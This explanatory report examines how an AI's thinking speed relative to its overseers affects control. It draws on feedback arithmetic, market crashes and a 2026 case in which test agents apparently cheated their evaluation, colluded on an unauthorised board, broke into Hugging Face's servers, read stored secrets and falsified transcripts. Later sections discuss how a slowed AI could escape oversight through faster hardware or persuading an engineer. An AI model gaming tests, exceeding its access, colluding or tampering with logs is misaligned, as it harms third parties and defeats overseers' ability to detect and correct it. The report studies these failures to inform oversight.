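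If overseers know the growth rate a, the delay and their own recent corrections, they can also predict how large the error is now and respond to that. With perfect knowledge, they could cope with a delay of any length. But a small measurement mistake grows at the same rate as the error. When the delay is ten times 1/a, the mistake multiplies by about 22,000 before they can act.

In other ways, the equation is too optimistic. It includes only one error, visible to everyone, and sets no limit on how strongly people can push back. Real overseers may have to watch thousands of processes with a small staff. The equation also leaves out attempts to avoid correction, but an AI that hid its mistakes would lengthen the delay.

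The largest uncertainty is whether the growth rate rises with r at all. Doubling an AI's thinking speed might double the growth rate of a problem that consists entirely of thinking, such as a flawed line of research. It would have much less effect on a problem that depends on how quickly customers place orders. The 21-minute figure therefore assumes that the whole process is 100 times faster, which r = 100 does not guarantee.

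### How speed leads to loss of control

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used delayed feedback to explain several effects of faster computing. Sandberg writes that when a controller becomes fast enough to keep up with the process it controls, the system can suddenly become stable and far more useful. But if the process speeds up and the controller doesn't, a system that worked well may become worse than useless.

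If an AI and its overseers speed up equally, control gets no harder, because multiplying a by 100 and dividing τ by 100 leaves aτ unchanged. This is a serious objection to any argument based only on the speed of AI systems, since their overseers may use equally fast tools. But the whole response has to speed up, including noticing the problem and carrying out the decision. If a tool cuts the time to raise an alarm from an hour to a second, but a person still takes two hours to decide what to do, the response delay falls only from three hours to about two.

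Sandberg distinguishes three ways of losing control. In the simplest, direct loss of control, the people or systems in charge, like Wiener's driver, can't follow what is happening or can't work out what to do in time.

Control can also fail when every part of a system works properly but the parts together behave badly, which Sandberg calls emergence. Costs and delays normally keep a disturbance from building on itself. Faster computing and communication reduce them, so a disturbance can spread before anyone steps in, as has happened in financial markets. Sandberg's most extreme example, which he described as conjectural in 2018, is an AI that writes a better AI, which writes a better one still. A faster overseer may not help much if it watches the parts one at a time, since each part is working properly.

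The last kind is asynchrony, in which parts of a system need to act together but can't coordinate. Sandberg's example is an empire whose army takes longer to reach a rebellious province than the rebels need to dig in. Empires dealt with this by giving local governors the power to act alone, which made it easier for them to rebel. Faster computers make this problem worse because signals already travel at close to the speed of light, which is about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, and can't get much faster.

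Two kinds of speed gap can make a machine hard to control. A cybernetic gap is between a process and whatever is supposed to control it. An ethical gap is between computation and the human world, and it makes it hard for people to set the goals that computers pursue. Sandberg illustrates the conflict between fast action and human judgement with drone pilots. As the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part and limits its performance the most. But the pilot also has to decide whether an attack is right, and that takes time. Nuclear missiles raise the same problem. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call, but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi.

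A company could close a cybernetic gap by having one AI supervise another at the same speed, but the ethical gap would remain because people would still need as long as before to decide what the supervising AI should allow. Competition may widen the ethical gap. Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with each other and minimize contact with people.

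Sandberg's paper is most useful for showing that "too fast to control" covers several different failures, which may need different fixes. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of them occurs.

### From loss of control to catastrophe

Losing control of a machine is not always a disaster. AI Impacts set out an argument that connects the two, with four premises:

1. Advances in AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
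2. Faster change leaves people with less meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The first premise covers more than thinking speed. AI could transform society quickly even if each system thought no faster than a person, because there could be so many of them. One counterargument AI Impacts lists is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. The premise is easier to defend now than when AI Impacts published it in 2024, since AI systems have begun to do a substantial share of AI research.

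The second premise is Wiener's point applied to a whole society, and it is hard to deny in general. The best objection is that AI will also make it quicker to detect and respond to dangers. This is Sandberg's condition again, and people could keep as much control as they had before if defences speed up as much as threats.

That objection is even stronger against the third premise, which requires human involvement to shrink almost to nothing. A process can be very fast and still have a few slow steps at which people make the important decisions. But competition may push people to hand over more of the process than they would like, including those steps.

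The fourth premise matters most, because without it the argument concludes only that people may no longer be in charge, not that this would be a catastrophe. AI Impacts' own counterargument is that deliberate steering may not have done much to keep civilisation going. Nobody planned the growth of cities or languages, for example, and people have done reasonably well out of both. But the people involved were pursuing their own interests and could abandon whatever didn't suit them. If machines made most of the decisions, that protection would disappear, and the outcome would depend heavily on the machines' goals.

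AI Impacts also lists two objections to the argument as a whole. The first is that claims that humanity will be destroyed need strong evidence, because such an event would be extremely rare. The second is that the argument seems to apply to many technologies, so it may not be a good guide to which of them are dangerous. The second objection is strong if the argument considers only speed. Computers have done multiplication faster than people for decades without threatening anyone, because multiplication gives a machine no way to act on the world and no goal that conflicts with anyone's interests.

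Speed alone gives a machine no reason to do harm. Samuel's point that machines have no will is relevant here, though it doesn't answer Wiener's argument about timing. An AI with the right goals could be a thousand times faster than its overseers and finish its work sooner. With slightly wrong goals, it could do a great deal of damage, without any malice, before anyone noticed. How likely that is depends on how well people can choose and test an AI's goals before it starts work. Being much faster than its overseers doesn't make the AI's goals worse, but it means people can correct fewer mistakes afterwards.

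## What has happened when automated systems acted faster than people could respond?

Automated trading programs have done serious damage before people could find the fault, even with experienced staff watching. In 2026, AI agents also did harm before anyone stopped them, but over days rather than minutes, and the company running them had overlooked or dismissed earlier warnings.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

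On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and had largely recovered by 3 p.m. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company left the selling to a program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five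 hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell by about 3%. They also traded heavily with one another, which pushed up the total volume. The mutual fund's program was set to sell faster when volume rose, so it sped up just as real buyers were becoming scarce.

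Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The market could evidently absorb the rest of the sale once buyers had returned.

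CME Group, which owns the exchange, said in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) that the five-second pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and so started the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can test what would have happened without it, but the timing fits CME's account. Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing, so much of the new buying probably came from other programs or from people who had already decided what they would pay.

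The pause applied only to futures, and trading in individual shares got worse after it. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically when prices fell too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Some staff tried to trade by hand but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume and had to limit themselves to a few companies' shares, while others left the market altogether.

With so few real offers left, some orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices, some as low as a cent, that firms post when they don't want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

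The five-second pause worked without anyone knowing what had caused the crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page that lists the official reports, regulators released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and the full account after 147 days. Even that account was incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating E-Mini prices, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

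CME still uses automatic pauses. They stopped trading in share-index futures several times on 9 April 2025, when news of a suspension of US tariffs moved prices sharply, according to Interactive Brokers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million from a fault that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC described the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

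Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, its technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran this program. One technician missed the eighth, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and never tested the old code again. The new code used the same switch that had once turned on the old code, so orders meant for the new feature activated the old code on the eighth server.

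When trading opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders for customer orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, it generated more than four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Its final loss averaged about $170,000 for every second the fault ran.

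Knight had a chance to find the fault before it cost anything. From about 8:01 a.m., its computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with the old code. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

Senior staff noticed the trouble when the market opened, because they saw positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which source the positions came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

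Knight's technology team then tried to diagnose the problem while the firm stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code too, and the losses grew faster. Unlike Wiener's driver, who hit the wall before he could react, Knight's staff had time to react but did the wrong thing because they had misunderstood the cause.

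Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. At the average pace that morning, the unwanted positions grew by that amount in less than a second. An automatic stop linked to the limit could have ended the incident almost at once. Knight already had such stops for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the program that failed. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

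### Price crashes shorter than a human reaction

Both of these incidents lasted long enough for people to watch them happen. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched millisecond records of US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for crashes and jumps that were over before a person could react.

An event counted as a crash if, in under 1.5 seconds, the price moved down at least ten times without moving up and fell by more than 0.8%. An upward spike had to meet the same conditions in reverse. The search found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. For comparison, Johnson and colleagues cited an estimate that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that their king is in check.

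They also found that the pattern of event sizes changed for events shorter than about a second, and concluded that the market enters a different, all-machine phase at that speed. They explained that very fast programs have time for only simple strategies, so many of them do the same thing. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, Johnson called such a group a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

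Many of these events have a simpler explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon, in a 2012 study of similar brief crashes, mainly blamed market rules and the splitting of trade among many exchanges. They pointed in particular to an order type that lets traders take the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A single large order of this kind can by itself use up several levels of offers in a fraction of a second. The choice of 0.8% also affects the count, since ordinary price swings are larger in a crisis. That makes it hard to interpret Johnson and colleagues' finding that the events became more common around the 2008 financial collapse.

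The count shows that machines often move prices faster than anyone can intervene. In terms of the delay inequality, every response came too late, but markets kept working through thousands of these events, most of which did little lasting damage.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to. It was measuring how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and the agents looked for a way to cheat on the test.

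*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

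The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 makes it possible to follow the response alongside the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on what becomes a shared board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
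| 5 July | Staff investigate a failed service, find that agents have taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Agents copy Hugging Face source code; the attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
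| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads staff to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private collections of code. Thirteen hours would still have been long enough for a person to step in if anyone had known what was happening.

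The agents had regained internet access more than three days before the break-in, so OpenAI had time to prevent it. The decision not to stop the test on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the message board's importance was not clear at the time to the leaders responsible for handling incidents.

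OpenAI discovered its part in the attack partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The two companies then realised they might be investigating the same incident.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they failed to act on one in June.

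### What the agents did after the alarm on 19 July

The best example of a race between the agents and the people overseeing them is from 19 July, when OpenAI's staff investigated an alert while agents were still active. Staff took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's passwords, keys and other secrets and gained control of more of its machines. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests, one agent completed its original exercise.

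At r = 10, five hours and 34 minutes would give a single agent nearly 56 hours of thinking time, although the agents spent part of that time waiting for other programs. Agents read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so even a response as quick as the one in the OpenAI case described earlier would have stopped them only minutes before they did so.

Staff can respond that quickly only if they know which run to stop. In July, they did not immediately know that the alert came from the tests. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

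The investigation of the attack has gaps. OpenAI commissioned it and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the company's response on 19 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it found changed the logs its monitors see. If agents did corrupt those logs, overseers would need longer to understand an incident, even if they noticed it quickly.

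### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

The agent's speed can hardly explain such a long delay. Even if OpenAI found out on 1 August, 44 days had passed, and an agent thinking at a hundredth of human speed would have had more than ten hours of thinking time, enough to use a website. OpenAI then took between ten days and almost six weeks to tell the government, and that delay had nothing to do with how fast an AI thinks.

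### Which delay mattered most?

The times below run from the start of the harm. For the Flash Crash, that is when prices began to fall steeply at 2:41 p.m. For Hugging Face, it is the first disclosure of its data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

| Case | How fast the harm came | Time to notice | Time to understand | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Over 5% in 4.5 minutes | Traders were already watching | 12 days for first findings, 147 for the full report | 4.5 minutes, by an automatic pause |
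| Knight Capital | About $10 million a minute | Almost none | Too long to prevent a wrong repair | About 45 minutes |
| Events found by Johnson and colleagues | Under 1.5 seconds | After the event | Cause still disputed | Ended without intervention |
| Hugging Face | 13 hours from first command to wide control | 8 days for OpenAI | 9 days | 8.5 days to stop the tests; the attack had already ended |
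| Medicare portal | Access on a single day | 6 to 11 weeks | Not known | Not known |

Imagining the same machine running more slowly helps identify the delay that mattered most. If Knight's faulty server had traded at a hundredth of its actual pace, 45 minutes of confusion would have cost about $4.6 million. Staff were watching and trying to help, but they couldn't understand the problem as fast as it grew. The same was true of people trading shares by hand during the Flash Crash. Human speed was therefore a real limit in the markets, although Knight could have avoided the incident by reading its e-mails.

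Speed seems to have mattered less in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took more than eight days (about 200 hours) to notice it. In that time, an agent thinking at human speed and working nonstop could have done five weeks of full-time work, and the attack needed much less. Slower agents would have given OpenAI longer to act on its earlier warnings, but staff had already seen the message board and let the test continue. Slowing the agents would also have delayed some of the alarms, because the agents' own activity triggered them.

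Nobody was looking closely enough, and the people who did look misjudged what they saw. The number of agents made monitoring harder. At ten seconds each, reading all 70,000 messages and files would take one person almost five weeks of full-time work. But reading a handful would have been enough to find out that supposedly isolated agents were talking to one another.

These five cases are not a fair sample. People can study an incident only if somebody notices it, and companies don't publish every failure. Incidents that staff stopped in time also attract less attention. The cases show which delays can allow harm, but not how often each one does.

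### How these cases differ from a fast-thinking mind

Trading programs are fast but simple. Knight's server could send thousands of orders a second, but it couldn't make a plan or stop staff from switching it off. It resembled a jammed accelerator more than a mind, so we can learn little about it from r.

The exchanges also had advantages that overseers of an AI might not have. They could stop all trading in a contract at once and cancel absurd trades afterwards. The five-second pause worked on programs that did not plan around it, but a mind at r = 1,000 would have 83 minutes of thinking time in those five seconds and might have prepared for the pause long before it came. So although the market cases are good evidence that people respond slowly, we can infer little from them about what a fast planner would do.

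OpenAI's agents could plan, share discoveries and change their approach when something failed, so they are closer to the mind in the thought experiment. But speed wasn't their only advantage, because hundreds of them worked at once and they were skilled at finding weaknesses nobody knew about. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and some of the tasks it set may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

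OpenAI's later experiments give the clearest evidence that something other than speed made the difference. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The new setup didn't require the model to think more slowly, though these are early results from the company itself.

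OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, because they kept looking for other routes after the intended one had failed. A faster agent reaches that point sooner, but a slower one could also reach it if nobody stopped it.

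## Would an AI much slower than people be harmless?

An AI that thought a thousand times more slowly than people would be much easier to control than a fast one, but it could still do serious harm. Its overseers would have to use the extra time and also watch anything fast that acted on its behalf, such as software it had written. Companies have no reason to run AI systems this slowly, so the arguments rest on arithmetic, one small experiment and some fiction.

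### A thousandfold advantage for the overseers

At r = 0.001, eight hours of thinking would take 333 days. If the system reasoned in words at the pace of human speech, it would produce about one word every six minutes and a 1,000-word plan in just over four days. Overseers could read each sentence as it appeared, ask an outside expert about anything odd, and hold a meeting before the next paragraph was finished. A plan that needed 1,000 hours of thought would take 114 years, and the overseers could switch the system off at any point.

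Overseers could also change the AI's surroundings while it was thinking. If they replaced a password every week, the AI would have ten minutes of thinking time to work out how to steal and use each one. Wiener's argument would then work in people's favour, because the AI would be acting on old information. If it needed an hour of thought to adjust to a change, its response would come six weeks late.

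A very low speed ratio would even make up for a good deal of carelessness by overseers. OpenAI took about eight days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At r = 0.001, an agent would have done only as much thinking in that time as a person does in about 12 minutes, so it probably would not have got far into an unfamiliar network.

### Stunting

Bostrom calls it "stunting" when developers deliberately limit an AI's abilities. They might give a system slow processors, little memory, or only part of the information it would need to cause trouble. In a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher lists stunting as one of Bostrom's four ways to limit what an AI can do. The others are boxing (restricting its contact with the outside world), giving it incentives to cooperate, and setting tripwires that shut it down at signs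 of danger. Bostrom thinks developers must have such measures in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful for anyone to impose them.

A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, worries that it is hard to stunt an AI just enough that it can't improve itself but is still useful. At r = 0.001, a system running nonstop does less than nine hours of thinking a year, too little to be of much use for most purposes. At r = 0.1 it does 876 hours, nearly half of a person's working year, but that might also be enough for it to find a way to make itself faster.

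### Running an AI on something that stays slow

An operator who slows an AI on an ordinary computer can easily speed it up again. Lester Leong's 2024 essay *Slowed ASI* (artificial superintelligence) therefore proposes running a highly capable AI on a physical medium that nobody could speed up beyond a certain point. His candidates include computers that calculate with reactions between strands of DNA, enzymes, or a chemical mixture whose regular oscillations can serve as signals.

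Leong's reasoning starts from a formula:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

If developers raise the quality of an AI's thinking, they can keep the total within safe limits by cutting its speed by at least as much. He imagines a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten. In a later post, he imagines Einstein's own brain slowed so that the work takes 40 years. The theory is just as good, but people have had much longer to follow the reasoning.

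The example shows that slow thinking can be excellent, but a fourfold slowdown barely helps overseers. Eight hours of thought would take 32 hours, and a system left running over a long weekend could do more than two eight-hour days of work. At r = 0.001 overseers would have plenty of time, but Einstein's ten years would become ten thousand. It may be hard to find a speed at which people can examine everything and the system can still finish anything important.

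The formula has problems too. It implies that a thousand copies at a thousandth of human speed can do as much as one person, which is wrong for work in which each step depends on the last. Quality also has no unit, so developers couldn't tell whether they had reduced speed enough to offset it. Vinge's example of a very fast dog suggests that speed can't make up for poor quality. If so, slowness may not offset very high quality either.

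One reader of *Slowed ASI* suggested that it would be easier to slow an AI down on standard computers than to run it on a special medium. The reader supposed that the special medium's advantage was to stop the AI from spreading to other machines or speeding itself up. The AI might still write a version of itself for ordinary hardware, but the reader thought that having to do so would be a large obstacle. Leong agreed that ordinary computers would do for experiments, but he doubted that even old ones would stay slower than people, because better programs might one day give a computer from the 1980s the abilities of GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023.

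Leong's plan for training seems a more serious weakness. He suggests starting the AI on fast hardware, then moving it to the slow medium to finish its development. Anyone who kept or stole a copy from the first stage could go on running it at full speed. A slow medium may also have high throughput. A test tube holds an enormous number of DNA strands that react at the same time, so a DNA computer could do a lot of work even though each reaction is slow.

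Leong first argued that his proposal was different from boxing, because people could monitor a slowed AI and intervene. In his later post, *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, he conceded that slow computers alone would be just another box, because a superintelligence given long enough would find a way out and move to faster hardware. He now claimed only that slowness could give weaker overseers enough time to supervise the AI and teach it the right aims.

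That version adapts a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which many copies of a trusted AI help train a smarter one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that good aims would survive being passed through so many agents. Leong hopes to avoid this problem by giving one overseer more time instead of adding overseers.

### A slowed-down model plays StarCraft

Leong used StarCraft II, a computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time, to test how much slowness hurts a capable system. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI language model, received written summaries of the game and replied with lists of actions, averaging about six seconds per reply. Leong added artificial delays, which left the model's abilities unchanged, and had it play ten games at each speed against the game's easiest built-in opponent.

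| Speed compared with normal | Average time per reply | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 seconds | 10 |
| One half | 12 seconds | 10 |
| One third | 18 seconds | 9 |
| One quarter | 25 seconds | 7 |
| One fifth | 31 seconds | 2 |
| One sixth | 37 seconds | 0 |

Even the model's normal speed was a handicap against better players. In an earlier study, the game paused until the model replied, and the model won 11 of 20 games against a harder opponent. When Leong repeated this without the pauses, the model won no games.

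With ten games at each speed, the difference between nine wins and seven could easily be chance, but the drop from ten to none could not. Leong thinks the model kept choosing the right actions but chose them too late. One of its replies from a losing game suggests it also played badly. Almost 14 minutes in, it still described the game as at an early stage and had more than 12,000 units of the game's currency unspent.

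A reader of *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* objected that tests like this make slow agents look safer than they are, because nobody had trained the model to play slowly. A good slow player would build defences that fire without orders and concentrate on its economy and long-term strategy. Leong replied that a model that reasons at length might infer that it was too slow and change its approach without extra training. If he is right, slowness will protect people less as models get better at reasoning.

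Slowness is also an unusually large disadvantage in the game, because the opponent attacks even when it hasn't noticed a threat, whereas an AI's overseers will probably leave it alone until they see something wrong.

### Slow thinking can still be decisive

Some ideas do harm no matter how long they took to find. Suppose an AI at r = 0.001 looks for a serious flaw in widely used software, and a skilled person would need 40 hours to find it. The AI takes four and a half years, and then about ten hours to write a 100-word description that anyone could use. Its overseers have years to anticipate this, but they can do so only if they can tell what the AI is working towards.

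More time may not give people that understanding. Leong cites the common claim that chimpanzees wouldn't discover relativity even in a million years. He suggests that people, unlike chimpanzees, may have general intelligence, which would let them catch up with any smarter mind given enough time. His StarCraft games don't test this, and he accepts that a large enough gap in the quality of thinking might outweigh any slowdown.

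Whether a slow AI would be harmless probably depends on the type of work it does. Mathematicians can often check a proof that they couldn't have found, so extra time helps them a great deal. It is harder to check advice that is correct in every detail but serves a purpose the reader hasn't guessed.

### Letters and email hide slowness

People notice a delay of a few seconds in a spoken conversation, but waiting a day for a written reply seems normal. The times below are for an AI that starts its reply immediately.

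| Speed ratio r | Reply needing 1 minute of thought | Reply needing 10 minutes | Reply needing 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours |
| 0.01 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours | 4 days |
| 0.001 | 17 hours | 1 week | 6 weeks |

At r = 0.01, the AI could answer most emails by the next day. At r = 0.001, it could still pass for a busy person if it kept its messages short.

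The staff who run the system would know how slow it is, but other people might not. If it persuaded or hired some of them, they would carry out its instructions at normal human speed. Many powerful organisations work in a similar way. A company board that meets for six hours, four times a year, spends 24 of the year's 8,760 hours making decisions together. If the board were a single mind that thought only in meetings, r would be about 0.003, but the company's employees could still build or close factories.

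### The Mailman in *True Names*

In *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a virtual world, Vinge imagined a machine that hides its slowness. The machine, called the Mailman, belongs to the group but communicates only through a teleprinter. The others type a message, and "in an hour or a week" the printer produces an answer of up to several thousand words. At first they find these conversations too dull to bother with. Later they suspect that the Mailman helped overthrow the government of Venezuela and is planning to take over everything else.

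The hero, Mr. Slippery, assumes the delays are a trick, because the Mailman can also do many things very quickly. His ally Erythrina realises that ordinary programs do the quick things and that the mind behind them really needs at least an hour to reply. She concludes that the Mailman is half an hour away at the speed of light, probably in the asteroid belt, and that he may be the start of an alien invasion.

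The two hackers destroy the Mailman with the help of the US government's computers, and Erythrina later works out what it was. The National Security Agency had tried to build a program that could protect computer systems by itself. Managers cancelled the project, but somebody had probably left a copy running by mistake, and it grew unnoticed. It needed hours of processing for a few seconds of awareness, so by the end it had been conscious for only 15 or 20 hours in several years of running. If "several" means three to five, r was between about 0.0003 and 0.0008.

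Fiction is not evidence that this could happen, and some of the story's details are inconsistent. At r = 0.0005, the Mailman has five minutes of thinking time a week, enough to speak about 800 words. It couldn't have composed several thousand unless its ordinary programs wrote most of them. Those programs were also good enough to pass for people most of the time, so some of the danger came from fast AI that a slow one was using.

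Vinge identified a weakness in the argument that a slow AI would be harmless. People had time to stop the Mailman but didn't use it because they didn't know they had it. When the hackers noticed the delay, they misunderstood its cause.

### Fast software and many copies

A slow AI can write ordinary software, which runs as fast as the computer allows. If a program takes a skilled person four hours to write, an AI at r = 0.001 needs 167 days. Once running, the program could send thousands of messages a second. In the 45 minutes that Knight Capital's faulty server ran, an AI at r = 0.001 would have done less than three seconds' worth of human thinking, so it couldn't supervise its own program any better than Knight's staff supervised theirs.

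People could read the program during the 167 days and refuse to run it. That would be a good safeguard if the AI had no other way to start the program. The overseers would have to review code before it ran, because the AI's slowness would give them no extra time afterwards.

Many slow copies can also do a lot of work together. Ten thousand copies at r = 0.001 do ten hours of human thinking every hour. If a 1,000-hour job can be split into independent six-minute pieces, they finish it in about four days, while a single copy would need 114 years. If the job also includes one hour of thinking that can't be split up, such as combining the results, that hour adds about six weeks.

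Running many copies therefore restores total output but doesn't speed up any single chain of reasoning. Overseers would still have weeks to interrupt a plan that needed a long chain of reasoning, but they would have far more to read. If each copy produced words at the slowed-down equivalent of speaking pace, 10,000 copies would produce 1,600 words a minute, enough to keep six or seven people reading around the clock.

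### Moving the program to faster hardware

The speed ratio depends on both the program and the machine running it. If somebody moves a program from a machine where r = 0.001 to one where r = 10, an hour of its thinking takes six minutes instead of six weeks. A safety procedure that relied on weeks of review would stop working the same day, even though the AI had learned nothing new.

The operator could move the AI to a faster machine for profit, a thief could run a stolen copy on one, or the AI could arrange the move itself. The AI would need to succeed only once, and an email persuading an engineer that a faster machine would save money could be enough.

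Vinge also considered slow minds in the 1993 essay in which he argued that nobody could confine a mind a million times faster than its keepers. He thought people might create a human-equivalent AI on weak hardware if they accepted that it would be "literally slow", but he called this far-fetched. He expected the software to be so hard to write that computers would be considerably more powerful than brains before anyone succeeded. If so, the first such AI would be slow only if its owner chose to keep it slow.

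### What slowness costs

That choice would be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI does work for which a person would charge $100 an hour. Running nonstop, it would earn $876 a year at r = 0.001, $876,000 at human speed, and nearly $9 million at r = 10. Whatever the hourly rate, income from work that people can also do rises in direct proportion to r.

Sandberg lists timeliness, earlier results and higher productivity among the benefits of faster computing. Work can lose all its value if it comes too late, like a weather forecast that arrives after the storm. An operator might accept the slowness if the AI could produce something no person could, such as a cure for a disease, but would then have an even stronger reason to want the next cure sooner.

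Small increases in speed would be tempting because each would seem safe. Doubling r from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the income and still leaves the AI 500 times slower than people, but ten doublings from 0.001 bring it to about human speed.

Competitors add to the pressure. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman AI would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. He was writing about rules built into the AI's mind, but the argument applies at least as well to speed, which customers notice more easily. A company that slows its own AI also doesn't slow anyone else's. The reader who commented on *Slowed ASI* similarly doubted that proposals to start again with a safer design had much chance, because AI was advancing too quickly.

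### When slowness protects

Slowness can protect people if all of these conditions hold:

1. Everything that acts for the AI is slow too, or people check it first. This includes software, other AI systems and human helpers.
2. All the copies together produce no more than the overseers can read.
3. The overseers can see the AI's reasoning and understand it well enough to recognise a dangerous plan.
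4. Nobody can run the same program faster somewhere else.
5. The overseers look often enough, and have the power to stop what they find.

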